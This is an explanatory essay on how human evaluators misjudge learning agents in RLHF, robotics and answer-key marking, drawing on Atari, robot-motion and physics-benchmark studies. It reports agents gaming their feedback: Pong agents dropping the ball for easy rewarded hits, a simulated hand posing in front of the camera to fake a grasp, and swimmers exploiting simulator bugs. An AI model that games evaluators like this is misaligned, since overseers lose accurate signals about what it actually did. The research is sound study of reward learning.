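The agents in these experiments are primitive by current standards, but the game score still independently checks the evaluators. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task. The contractors then compared pairs of one- to two-second clips, taking three to five seconds per pair on average. On most of the seven games, human labels did about as well as the same number of artificial labels or slightly worse, and often only about as well as 40% fewer artificial labels.

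The clear failure was in Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour. The agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of this game may be confusing and hard to evaluate. They also found that the reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips, though less per frame. But they trained only one agent per game on human labels, so the failure could also be due to bad luck.

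In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games using recordings of an expert player and up to 6,800 clip comparisons per game. Each clip lasted about 1.7 seconds, or 25 of the agent's steps. The contractors who compared clips had no experience of reinforcement learning, and the researchers told them to judge only the outcome visible in the clip, which in effect meant rating by partial return.

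The contractors didn't fully comply with their instructions. In Pong and Breakout, where the player hits a ball with a paddle, they prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points. Under the resulting reward model, it was sometimes worth dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, a treasure hunt full of traps, they punished deaths, which the game's score doesn't penalise, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, probably to encourage this, but the agent got stuck repeating fruitless behaviour in what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits".

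In these three games, human labels did clearly worse than artificial ones. In most of the others, the results were similar.

### Ratings as teaching signals

People who rate a learner may be trying to teach it, and teachers give praise differently from how a reward function assigns reward. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without stepping in the garden. Each dog took a single step, and the participant responded on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats.

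The researchers then added up each person's responses around a six-step loop that leads up the path and back through the garden to the start. For 36 of the 39 people, the total was positive. A dog that only wanted to collect treats would have kept walking the loop and never gone into the house. Of the participants, 92% said a dog would accept two scoldings to get four praises, so they weren't assuming that dogs ignore the future. They seem to have used praise to tell the dog that a step was right, without considering what the praise would add up to.

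About half of the participants praised correct steps and punished wrong ones, while many others praised any step that stayed on the path, even if it led away from the house. Only one person's responses looked designed for a learner that maximises reward. In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight game days. They gave less praise as the dog improved, but when it walked the loop on the last day, 24 of them still gave feedback that added up to a positive total.

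Praise for a correct step is close to regret, because both depend on whether the step was right in the circumstances. But praise gives a correct step a positive number where regret would give it zero, and positive numbers add up when the agent repeats a loop. The same thing happens in the Pong result, where the agent misses the ball, the game restarts, and the agent gets another easy hit. The contractors may have praised hits because a learner should hit the ball, without meaning that hits are worth more than points.

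### Mistaken judgement or a different goal?

Ibarz and colleagues considered four reasons why an agent trained on human labels might score badly: the reward model fits the labels poorly, the agent fails to maximise the learned reward, the evaluators make mistakes, or the evaluators want something other than a high score. Reward models trained on artificial labels mostly tracked the score well, so a poor fit was not the main problem.

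The researchers tested the effect of mistakes by adding errors to the artificial labels at various rates. Their human evaluators made mistakes on 5 to 10% of comparisons. Errors at that rate made little difference in most games but seriously harmed performance in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare and few comparisons are very informative. Random mistakes therefore explain part of the failure in Montezuma's Revenge and probably little of the results in Pong and Breakout. The 5 to 10% figure counts wrong comparisons, so it doesn't measure how often evaluators rejected correct behaviour.

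Ibarz and colleagues attribute the rest to evaluators who wanted to teach something other than the game's score, but some of these judgements were probably mistakes. Two evaluators can give the same low rating to a jump that earns points but kills the character, for different reasons. One wants the character to survive, even if it scores less, and so has a different goal and isn't making a mistake. The other wants points and marks the jump down because a dead character can't collect any more, which is a forecast that may be wrong.

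Researchers could distinguish misjudgement from a different goal by showing the evaluator the rest of the game and the final score, then asking again. If the evaluator changes their answer, they had misjudged the clip; otherwise, they have a different goal. The Atari experiments didn't include this step. In Pong, misjudgement or teaching seems more likely than a different goal, because few people want a player to miss the ball on purpose. Montezuma's Revenge is less clear, since many people would dislike seeing the character die whatever the score.

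### Games in which human labels did better

Human labels sometimes work better than artificial ones, which suggests that looking ahead does not usually lead evaluators astray. In Beamrider, a shooting game, Ibarz and colleagues found that human labels did better, probably because the evaluators rewarded useful intermediate steps. In Enduro, a racing game, Christiano and colleagues found that people tended to reward any progress towards passing another car. Their agent outperformed one that was trained on the true score with the same kind of algorithm and rarely managed to pass cars by trial and error.

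Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) made a larger comparison in *Uni-RLHF*. They hired about 100 crowd workers with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics, and collected 2,000 comparisons for each of five Atari games. The table gives average game scores over three training runs, with standard deviations.

| Game | Artificial labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 |
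| Breakout | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 |
| Enduro | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 |
| Pong | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| Q*bert | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 |

Human labels outperformed artificial ones in all five games, but the difference is clear only in Breakout and Q*bert. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people notice details that a simple reward function doesn't capture, and that artificial labels are short-sighted. The Q*bert result also weakens the idea that clips of this game are too confusing to judge. Ibarz and colleagues had already found that human labels for Q*bert didn't reflect fine distinctions, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but matched the score well over longer stretches.

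In simulated driving, agents trained on human labels succeeded 71% of the time on average, compared with 63% for agents trained on artificial labels. Results were more mixed on the robot tasks, where agents trained on artificial labels often did better.

Yuan and colleagues took more care over their labels than most, giving workers five examples with detailed analysis and discarding labels from people who disagreed too often with experts. On one driving task, these steps raised agreement with the experts to 98%. This filtering removes careless answers, but it would keep a wrong rejection of correct behaviour if the experts made the same mistake.

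These comparisons are also flawed because artificial labels usually come from the reward inside the clip, so they would favour the car heading for the wall. Where human labels do better, the likely reason is that people can predict some of what happens outside the clip. Worse results could come from carelessness, a bad forecast, a habit of using ratings to teach, or a different goal.

The way the agents learned may explain why human labels did no harm in Pong this time. Yuan and colleagues trained their agents only on recorded play, using a method that discourages actions missing from the recordings. These agents had little chance to discover that they could drop the ball and collect an easy hit. Ibarz and colleagues' agents kept playing throughout training, so they had plenty of chances to find such loopholes.

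## False beliefs about the environment and the agent's abilities

An evaluator who judges a clip by what is likely to happen next relies on beliefs about the dynamics (the rules by which actions change the environment) and about how well the agent will act from there on. They might reject a path along a cliff edge because they think the ground is slippery, or because they expect the agent to stumble even though they know the ground is firm.

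Both beliefs enter the calculation as the same number, p, the chance of a fall somewhere along the edge. The edge path has an expected return of 8 × (1 − p) − 100 × p, which is 8 − 108p. The detour has a return of 4, so the edge path is better when p is below 1 in 27, or a little under 4%. An evaluator who puts p at 10% will prefer the detour whether they attribute the risk to the ground or to the agent, so we can't tell from their choice which belief they hold.

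False beliefs about the environment and about the agent's abilities need different corrections. Reliable information about the ground provides a lasting correction to a false belief about it, but a belief about the agent's abilities can be true in the first week of training and false in the fifth, because training changes the agent.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) argued in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* that a person's action may look like a mistake in the real environment but be nearly optimal in the environment they have in mind. Their evidence, from simulations and a study with 12 participants, concerned people's own actions, not their ratings of an agent.

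### A randomised trial with stable and slippery ground

Most algorithms that learn rewards from people assume matched dynamics, meaning that the person's beliefs about how the world works are correct. Shaheen and colleagues tested whether people with different beliefs give different feedback. The participants who planned Elfie's route to the cookie all had the same goal, and only the information they were given about the ground varied.

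The researchers randomised this information in two stages. Each participant first saw maps showing either dry grass or ice and snow. As a baseline, participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on two plans, one next to the holes and one well away from them, and then drew a route. They then read one of two randomly assigned texts. One said that "On stable ground, cliff edges are completely safe", and the other warned of "extremely slippery tiles that slope towards the cliffs". Some participants therefore saw ice and then read that cliff edges were safe. Both texts described the ground without recommending a route, because the researchers wanted to change people's beliefs rather than give them orders.

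Participants then rated the risk of the plan next to the holes again and played three games in random order, with five scored rounds of each:

- **Comparison.** They chose between two routes, one based on the best policy for stable ground and the other on the best policy for slippery ground, both with some random noise.
- **Correction.** They dragged points on a planned route to change it.
- **Off-switch.** They placed up to five obstacles on a planned route. Elfie's plan stayed the same up to the obstacle and changed from there. This is much milder than switching an agent off for good.

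The researchers scored the feedback by using dynamic time warping to measure how close each resulting route was to the best routes for stable and slippery ground. This method lines up two paths point by point, stretching them where necessary, and adds up the distances between them. A high score means the participant steered Elfie towards a route suited to slippery ground.

The text had a large effect. People who read that the ground was safe scored about one standard deviation lower than people who read the warning. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores typically spread around their average.)

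### How much of the effect ran through beliefs

A frightening text could change feedback without changing what people believe about the ground, for example by hinting at what the researchers want. Shaheen and colleagues therefore used mediation analysis to split the text's effect on feedback into an indirect effect, which came from changing this belief, and a direct effect, which is the rest. They estimated how much the text changed the slip rating, and how much feedback varied with the slip rating among people who had read the same text. The indirect effect is the product of these two estimates.

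| | Grass maps | Ice maps |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the safe text on the slip rating | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Change in feedback per unit of slip rating | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| 95% interval for the indirect effect | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
| Direct effect | −0.475 | −0.662 |

The units are standard deviations, and the minus signs mean that the safe text lowered the slip rating and moved feedback towards routes for stable ground. On the grass maps, the safe text shifted feedback by about 0.6 standard deviations through the slip rating. Neither interval includes zero, so the effects are unlikely to be due to chance. The slip rating accounts for about 56% of the total effect (direct plus indirect) on grass and 33% on ice. The difference between the two indirect effects could easily be due to chance, since its interval, −0.641 to 0.102, includes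 zero.

The direct effects are also too large to attribute to chance. They may have arisen partly because some participants guessed what the researchers expected. A single five-point question is also a crude measure of what someone believes about a landscape, so part of the "direct" effect may have come from beliefs that the question didn't measure.

The evidence that beliefs affect feedback is weaker than the evidence that the texts affect beliefs, because only the texts were randomised. A nervous person might both rate the edge as riskier and choose longer routes. The analysis adjusts for each person's baseline answers, which removes some of this problem but probably not all.

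Neither the direct effect of the text nor the effect of the belief differed significantly between the three games. Evaluators' false beliefs will therefore probably still matter if a developer replaces comparisons with corrections.

The sample was narrow. About 81% of participants were undergraduates, 97% had ties to Arizona State University, and their average age was 20. I expect the effect to have the same direction in other people, but its size may differ.

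 The texts were also drastic. Real evaluators seldom read that an edge is completely safe, and subtler misconceptions may change feedback less.

Unlike these participants, most evaluators see the agent act. Watching Elfie cross the ice a few times without slipping would probably have changed some participants' minds. Shaheen and colleagues doubt it would have changed all of them, because people often keep their beliefs about risk despite contrary evidence.

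The trial also doesn't measure how often evaluators are wrong. The games didn't define whether the ground was stable, so participants who read the warning and kept Elfie away from the holes acted sensibly on the information they had. Their feedback would contain false rejections only if someone used it to train an agent for stable ground.

### Beliefs about who will carry on

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar and colleagues study the evaluator's belief about the agent's competence. They build this belief into the comparison formula. For two actions a and b in the same situation, and with β set to 1, it becomes

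P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Q(a) − Q(b))))

where Q is the expected return from taking the action now and then following the policy that the evaluator believes the agent has. The regret score from the study of the delivery van assumes perfect play afterwards, so under regret an evaluator's opinion of the agent makes no difference.

Under the belief-based formula, two evaluators who want the same thing and know the ground is firm can still prefer different paths if they disagree about the agent's abilities. An evaluator who trusts the agent's footing expects 8 from the edge path and 4 from the detour, and prefers the edge path 98% of the time. An evaluator who thinks the agent has a 10% chance of stumbling off expects −2.8 from the edge path, and prefers it about 0.1% of the time.

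Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people for a driving study to test whether people's preferences depend on such beliefs. They primed one group to think of the agent as a safe driver and another to think of it as unsafe, and compared both with a control group. The analysis covered 46 people in each group.

The two primed groups had different preferences (p = 0.015), meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 1.5% of the time if the priming had no effect. Because three groups allow three comparisons, a common correction lowers the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, which the result only just meets.

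The difference between the primed groups had a Cliff's delta of 0.31. Cliff's delta is the probability that a randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring group scores higher than a randomly chosen person from the other group, minus the probability that they score lower. Without ties, 0.31 means those probabilities are about 66% and 34%, so the groups' scores overlapped a lot.

Neither primed group differed significantly from the control group, so the study can't show whether the safe priming made people bolder, the unsafe priming made them more cautious, or both. The analysis also used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, so it provides little evidence about hesitant evaluators. The study is weaker evidence than the trial with Elfie, but it also suggests that people's preferences depend on more than what they want.

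### How people form beliefs about an agent's abilities

People often judge an agent's abilities from a few examples. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how they do this. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and then asked again. They collected 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks.

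For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds at all. When they did, the changes were regular enough for a program to predict. But these patterns were a rather poor match for the largest models of the time, such as GPT-4. After short interactions, people became overconfident about these models, and when the stakes were high, a more capable model could do worse on the questions people chose to give it.

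Vafa and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees it succeed at some mathematics may conclude that it can do all mathematics. A weaker model that can do only arithmetic may serve the same user better, because the user won't ask it about calculus.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people tended to overestimate AI agents' abilities relative to their own. They also expected an agent's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

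Overestimating an agent leads mainly to false approvals, since the evaluator accepts plans that the agent can't carry out. But evaluators who expect abilities to go together could also make false rejections. If they see an agent fail at something easy, they may distrust it on something hard that it does well. Neither study involved people rating behaviour for training, and both predate much stronger systems, so they don't show which error is more common among evaluators today.

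Evaluators can also rate an agent more generously when they have a low opinion of it, as they did with the virtual dogs in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the same step an average of 9.8 if the researchers had called their dog "bad", −18.3 if they had called it "alright" and −10.8 if they had called it "good".

These participants seem to have used their opinion of the dog as a standard of comparison. In the belief-based formula, evaluators use their opinion to predict what will happen, so a difficult action by an agent they consider bad looks dangerous. Both effects could influence the same rating. A developer who knows only that an evaluator has a low opinion of the agent can't tell whether the ratings will be too harsh or too kind.

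### When the cautious evaluator is right

The best path depends on the abilities of the agent taking it, as it does for a driver near a cliff. An evaluator who rejects the path along the edge because they expect the agent to stumble may therefore be right.

*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) compares two standard learning algorithms in a grid with a cliff, where the agent explores by choosing a random action 30% of the time. Q-learning values each action as if all later actions will be optimal, and it learns to walk right along the edge. SARSA accounts for the agent's actual behaviour, including its random moves, and learns to keep a safe distance.

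SARSA's safer path makes sense with this much exploration. If a random move is equally likely to go in any of four directions, the agent has a 7.5% chance of falling at each edge square and a 54% chance of falling while crossing ten of them. But developers often switch off the random moves after training, and then the edge path is better. An evaluator who marks down the edge path after seeing the agent fall during training makes a false rejection only if the random moves will stop.

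Whether move 37 was a good move also depends on the player. KataGo's estimate assumes that a very strong player will play the moves that follow. A beginner probably couldn't have made use of the stone a hundred moves later, and for a beginner the stone might have been worth less than the territory White got in return.

The next table shows the result of each belief at the cliff. The ground there is firm, and the trained agent either never falls from the edge path or falls 10% of the time.

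| | Trained agent never falls | Trained agent falls 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator expects a steady agent** | Right approval of the edge path | False approval, which costs 6.8 |
| **Evaluator expects a clumsy agent** | False rejection, which costs 4 | Right rejection of the edge path |

Wrongly approving the edge path is the worse error here because a fall is so bad. An evaluator who doesn't know whether training will produce the clumsy agent should prefer the edge path only if they think the chance of that is below 37%.

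Dandekar and colleagues conclude that evaluators should not automatically judge actions as if the agent were perfect. In their simulated experiments, labels that assumed an optimal agent often led to a worse policy than labels based on more realistic beliefs. The useful belief is about what the agent will be able to do after training, which differs from both what a perfect agent could do and what the agent can do when the evaluator sees it.

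### How much a wrong belief can cost

Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage from a mismatch between the evaluator's beliefs and the ideal ones. In the simplest case, the wrong belief makes the evaluator prefer the worse of two actions, which has an expected return lower by δ. If the evaluator's answers contain no random noise and the agent learns exactly what they ask for, the loss in return is at most

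δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent can repeat the mistake at most once per step. The first mistake costs δ, the second γδ, the third γ²δ and so on, and these costs add up to δ / (1 − γ). Dandekar and colleagues extend the result to noisy answers and to beliefs that reverse more than one preference.

In the worst case, the loss is 10 times δ with a discount factor of 0.9, and 100 times δ with 0.99. At the cliff, the agent reaches the fork only once, so wrongly preferring the detour loses at most 4, whatever the discount factor. A warehouse robot that faces the same choice at every step could come much closer to the limit. To use the bound, a developer also has to know δ, which requires a good estimate of how the trained agent would fare after each action, and evaluators with false beliefs can't supply that estimate.

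### Keeping beliefs up to date

The ideal belief is hard to hold because it concerns an agent that doesn't exist yet, whose abilities will depend partly on the feedback. If evaluators keep an agent away from the edge, it gets no practice there and may stay clumsy, which then seems to justify their caution. Old judgements can also keep affecting training after the agent has changed. For instance, Christiano and colleagues kept training their reward model on comparisons that people had made when the agent could barely stand.

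Developers could help by telling evaluators what the trained agent will probably be able to do. The driving study suggests that such information can change evaluators' preferences, but the change helps only if the information is accurate. If a developer overstated the agent's abilities, evaluators would approve risky actions more often, and the agent would learn to attempt things it can't do.

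## Robots that move in ways people do not expect

People judge a robot's movement using their beliefs about its body as well as about the ground. Someone who assumes a robot arm bends and balances like a human arm may mistake an efficient movement for a clumsy one.

People make sense of behaviour by assuming that it achieves some goal efficiently, a habit psychologists call the principle of rational action. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) write in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* that infants show surprise when an action doesn't fit its goal, and that the principle also applies to how people see robots. But efficiency depends on the body and the surroundings, and observers can only judge it for the body and surroundings they imagine.

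### Predictable and legible motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties that people often confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer expects when they know the goal. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly work it out from the motion.

Moving predictably can conflict with making the goal clear when a robot reaches for one of two objects that stand close together. Suppose both objects are 40 cm ahead of the hand, one 10 cm to the left and one 10 cm to the right, and the robot is reaching for the right one. The predictable motion is a straight line, about 41 cm long. Halfway along it, the hand could still be going for either object.

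In a simplified version of Dragan and Srinivasa's model, the observer asks how much of a detour the movement so far would be for each object. The probability that the hand is going for the right one is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(detour for left − detour for right)))

with detours in units of 10 cm. Halfway along the straight line, the detour is 0 for the right object and 4.4 cm for the left one, so the probability is 61%. If the hand instead swings out to a point 15 cm to the right, the detours are 4.4 cm and 15.8 cm, and the probability rises to 76%. The whole reach is then about 11% longer, and an observer who already knows the goal will find it odd.

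Dragan and Srinivasa compared a straight reach with an exaggerated one by showing 432 people videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human arm. Some people imagined the reach they expected and then rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. They rated the straight reach 0.8 points higher on average. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the target, and they tended to be right sooner with the exaggerated reach. Both effects were small.

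The straight reach was no more predictable than the exaggerated one when HERB performed it. The researchers asked five more people what they expected of HERB and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another thought a robot would be more careful than a human. A third expected it to move one joint at a time, a fourth expected it to grasp the bottle from above, and the fifth thought it would push against the other object for support. Choosing one efficient-looking style therefore can't make a robot predictable to everyone.

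Exaggeration also stops helping after a point. The formula compares only the objects on the table, so the probability it gives the intended object keeps rising as the hand swings out further. But people can conclude that the robot is broken or doing something else. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw an extreme detour believed more strongly than those who saw a moderate one that the robot was going for neither object. If Redmond did first take move 37 for a transmission error, his reaction was similar.

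Evaluators who rate a robot for training usually know the task, so they gain little from legible motion, which is motion that makes the robot's goal clear to an observer. A reach that would help a human partner across the table may look like a waste of time to them.

### Planning to match what an observer expects

One way to avoid false rejections is to have the robot do what people expect. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, work with two models of the robot. One describes what its actions really do and cost. The other describes what the observer thinks they do and cost, and the best plan under this second model is the expected plan. The robot then looks for a plan that reaches the goal and minimises

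cost of the plan + λ × distance from the expected plan

where λ sets how much expectations count. Kulkarni and colleagues add the two terms without a weight, and *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes the more general weighted sum. Suppose the evaluator at the cliff expects the detour, and the edge path is at distance 1 from it. The edge path has a return of 8 and the detour 4, so the robot takes the edge path if λ is below 4 and the detour if it is above.

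The distance between a robot's plan and the plan people expect has to reflect the differences people notice. In one of Kulkarni and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car changes lanes and only then switches on its indicator, but people expect the indicator first. A distance based only on which actions the plans share is zero here, because both plans contain the same actions. The researchers therefore also compared the sequence of situations the car passed through and the causal links between actions. They trained a model to predict from these distances what fraction of a plan's actions people would label as explicable, meaning in line with their expectations.

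Ten people scored the explicable plans higher than the most efficient plans on all 13 new driving problems. The explicable plan was less efficient in seven of them. The other six show that a robot can sometimes meet expectations without losing efficiency, as when the car signals before it moves.

In the same study, a robot delivered drinks and electronic devices on a tray. The optimal plan under its model carried both together, while the explicable plan made separate trips. People preferred separate trips and gave the lowest scores to plans that stacked cups on top of devices. But a cup could tip and spill onto a device, and the robot's model didn't fully account for this risk, so the people who marked down the "optimal" plan may well have been right. A low score for such a plan is a false rejection only if the model accounts for everything that matters.

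Expectations also change while people watch. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) treats an action as consistent with expectations if it is a sensible next step from the robot's current position. By this measure, one strange turn at the start needn't make the rest of the journey look strange. A robot can also keep the better plan and explain it. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) weighs this option against changing the plan.

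### Explicable policy search

Gong and Zhang (2022), in *Explicable Policy Search*, extended this idea to reinforcement learning, where actions have uncertain outcomes and the agent has a policy instead of a fixed plan. Their agent maximises

expected return − λ × D

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the behaviour the agent produces and the behaviour the observer expects. To calculate D, take each possible trajectory, find the logarithm of how many times more likely it is for the agent than the observer believes, and average over what the agent does. D is zero if the two match exactly. If the agent always takes a route that the observer gives a 1% chance, D is log(100), or about 4.6.

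People can't state the probability of every trajectory, so they compare pairs of clips and choose the more expected one. The method fits a second reward function to their choices, using the comparison formula from RLHF, and adds it to the designer's reward. Ordinary ratings mix surprise with disapproval. Asking only about expectations separates the two, so the designer can decide how much surprise should count.

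Gong and Zhang tested the method on four maps with simulated observers who held false beliefs. On two maps, the observer wrongly believed the agent was more likely to fall into a pit when it was nearby. On the other two, the observer believed the agent slipped easily on ice but coped well with sand. The agent actually handled ice well, but it easily got stuck in sand on one of these maps and could cross sand with an added penalty on the other.

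An agent trained only to maximise return took the route along the top on both ice-and-sand maps. The explicable agent also took this route where sand was a trap, even though the observer expected a different one. Where sand only carried a penalty, it took the route the observer expected. The table gives average returns over 100 runs, with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal.

| Map | Return only | Explicable policy search | Expectations only |
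|---|---|---|---|
| First pit map | 97.5 | 95.5 | 74.5 |
| Second pit map | 95.7 | 94.1 | 23.3 |
| Sand traps the agent | 94.5 | 96.8 | −50.8 |
| Sand is passable but costly | 93.3 | 92.4 | 26.5 |

On three maps, meeting expectations lowered the return by 0.9 to 1.9 points. On the fourth, the explicable agent scored 2.3 points higher than the agent trained only on return, although both took the same route. Training an agent to meet expectations can't raise the best possible return, so this gap probably reflects imperfect training. The gap is also larger than any of the measured losses, so those are only rough estimates. The losses would probably be larger with more stubborn observers, since Gong and Zhang note that their simulated observers did not penalise the best behaviour as heavily as they could have.

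Training on expectations alone went much worse. Gong and Zhang attribute this mainly to the difficulty of learning from comparisons when rewards are rare or delayed, so the last column doesn't measure the harm from false beliefs alone.

The researchers also ran a small study in which a self-driving car follows another car on a sleety road and the car in front suddenly slows down. Of 14 participants, 12 expected braking to work well despite the sleet. The researchers used the participants' comparisons to train cars, then asked 11 new people to rate three of the cars from 1 to 10.

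| Car | What it does | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Explicable policy search | Brakes, then changes lane | 7.6 |
| Expectations only | Brakes and stays in lane, getting dangerously close | 5.9 |
| Return only | Changes lane at once | 5.0 |

Changing lane at once had the highest return but got the lowest rating. If people preferred the car that only braked, they rejected the better action in favour of a dangerous one. But with 11 raters and standard deviations above 2, the gap between 5.9 and 5.0 could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the three ratings differ is stronger (p = 0.037). Gong and Zhang compared the cars by their ratings and not by their returns, so we don't know how much lower the popular compromise's return was.

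Explicable behaviour also leaves the false belief in place. A passenger who sees the car brake first may become more confident that braking works on sleet. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest studying the extreme case, in which a robot deceives people by conforming to their wrong expectations.

### Efficient movements that looked wrong

A six-legged robot provides some of the best evidence that odd movement can be efficient. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used a simulator to find about 13,000 gaits, each the fastest they found for a particular combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground. When the real robot is damaged, it tries the most promising gait, measures its speed, and revises its predictions for similar gaits. It stops once a gait it has tried reaches 90% of the best speed it currently predicts for any gait. This typically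 took about a minute and eight trials for the four kinds of damage they tested.

They compared the results with a standard gait that engineers had designed by hand. The table gives speeds in metres per second, with medians for the learned gaits.

| Condition | Standard gait | Learned gait |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
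| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

If an evaluator had insisted on the familiar gait, the damaged robot would have barely moved. But that gait was designed for an intact robot, so the comparison doesn't rule out that a conventional-looking gait designed for five legs could also have worked.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes a simulated robot that, in one test, had to walk without any of its six feet touching the ground. The researchers assumed this was impossible, but the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This was the fastest gait the search found under that constraint, though not necessarily a fast way to walk.

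The same collection describes physical two-wheeled robots that had to find a light. The textbook solution steers towards it with small corrections. Some robots reversed into the light, and others got there by spinning. Spinning still worked at high motor speeds, when the textbook robot couldn't correct its course quickly enough. Although it looks wasteful, it also coped better with differences between individual robots and was less likely to get stuck in corners.

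An observer can misjudge a robot's movement by being wrong about how its body works. One simulated arm kept turning its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipping it back, so that the whole arm swung round. This would have been absurd with a working main motor, but a bug had disabled the motor, and the arm still reached its targets. The odd movement also led the researchers to the bug. An evaluator who simply marked the movement down would have missed the bug and the fact that the movement was correct for an arm without its main motor.

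People did not rate the movements for training in any of these cases, so the cases show that expectations can be wrong, but not how often ratings are. The collection also includes many odd movements that deserved suspicion. Some simulated swimmers gained free energy from errors in the simulator's physics by twitching small body parts very quickly. They scored well, but a person who said that nothing could swim that way would have been right. Cully and colleagues measured speed on a real robot, so the speeds they reported are convincing.

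### A hand in front of the camera

Even an evaluator with accurate beliefs about a robot's body can misjudge what it is doing when watching from a single viewpoint. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about its work with Christiano and colleagues, describes training a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by having people compare clips of its attempts. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so it looked as if it was grasping the object when it held nothing.

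This was a false approval. The evaluators knew what grasping was and wanted the robot to do it, but they couldn't judge depth. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

The same camera could cause the opposite error. If a hand grasped an object from behind, the object might hide the fingers, and the evaluator might think the hand had missed. Stricter marking would reduce the first error but make this one more common. Depth cues or a second camera can reduce both because they give the evaluator more information.

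### How people compare robots now

Recent evaluations use real or realistic robots and much more varied tasks. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) collected 612 comparisons of seven robot policies at seven universities. Evaluators set up their own scenes and ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which. They gave each a progress score from 0 to 100, then said which they preferred and why.

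Evaluators regularly gave both policies the same progress score but still clearly preferred one, for example because it moved faster or more confidently. Speed is a real advantage if time matters. Confidence is harder to interpret, since a hesitant robot may be about to fail or may be checking its grip. Atreya and colleagues let evaluators choose their own grounds for a preference, and recommend reporting rankings by both progress score and preference.

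Rankings based on such preferences still agreed well with a ranking based on progress scores from 4,284 runs, and better than conventional tests on a small set of fixed tasks did. But evaluators had also assigned the progress scores, so the comparison would not reveal a misjudgement that affected both the preferences and the scores.

Replacing the human judge with a model may not remove the problem. *R2S-Eval* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to compare videos from a calibrated simulation and rate which robot behaved better. Such a model could have learned people's expectations about movement from its training data.

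*RobotArena ∞* (2025), which has people compare pairs of simulated runs, found that their judgements were more accurate when they had to give a written reason. Developers could also use these reasons to separate complaints like "it dropped the cup" from those like "it moved strangely", and check the second kind against what the robot achieved.

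## Human marking of code, physics answers and treatment choices

Often a program marks an agent's answer before anyone looks at it, using an answer key or a set of tests. The mark still depends on the judgement of the person who wrote the key or tests before seeing what the agent would do. If the key or tests are wrong, or allow for only one of several good solutions, the program rejects a correct answer every time it comes up.

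### Research calculations in physics

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day. Formulas are awkward to mark because the same expression can be written in many ways, so the researchers asked for numerical results and marked those automatically.

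With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50. The researchers had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they reviewed these with the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. After the specialists corrected them, Astra's answer was right in every such case. Chandra and colleagues give no exact number, but even three wrong solutions out of 50 would be an error rate of 6% among people working in their own fields. Astra's answers were marked wrong because they differed from the specialists' incorrect ones, not necessarily because they were unintuitive.

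A check that only reviews disagreements between the agent and the answer key will miss cases where both give the same wrong answer. Such cases are unlikely when the answers are numbers this hard to guess, unless the agent and the key share an error. They may do so here, because some specialists used AI tools to work out their solutions. Disagreement from a strong agent also doesn't prove that the key is wrong. For example, Astra, working without web access, wrongly dismissed two solvable problems as impossible.

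The problem that Astra failed was to find a differential equation that reproduces a given curve. The specialist's solution used fractional derivatives and a time delay, which few people would expect from the wording. The researchers would have accepted any equation that fitted the curve well, even if it differed from the specialist's, but no agent found one.

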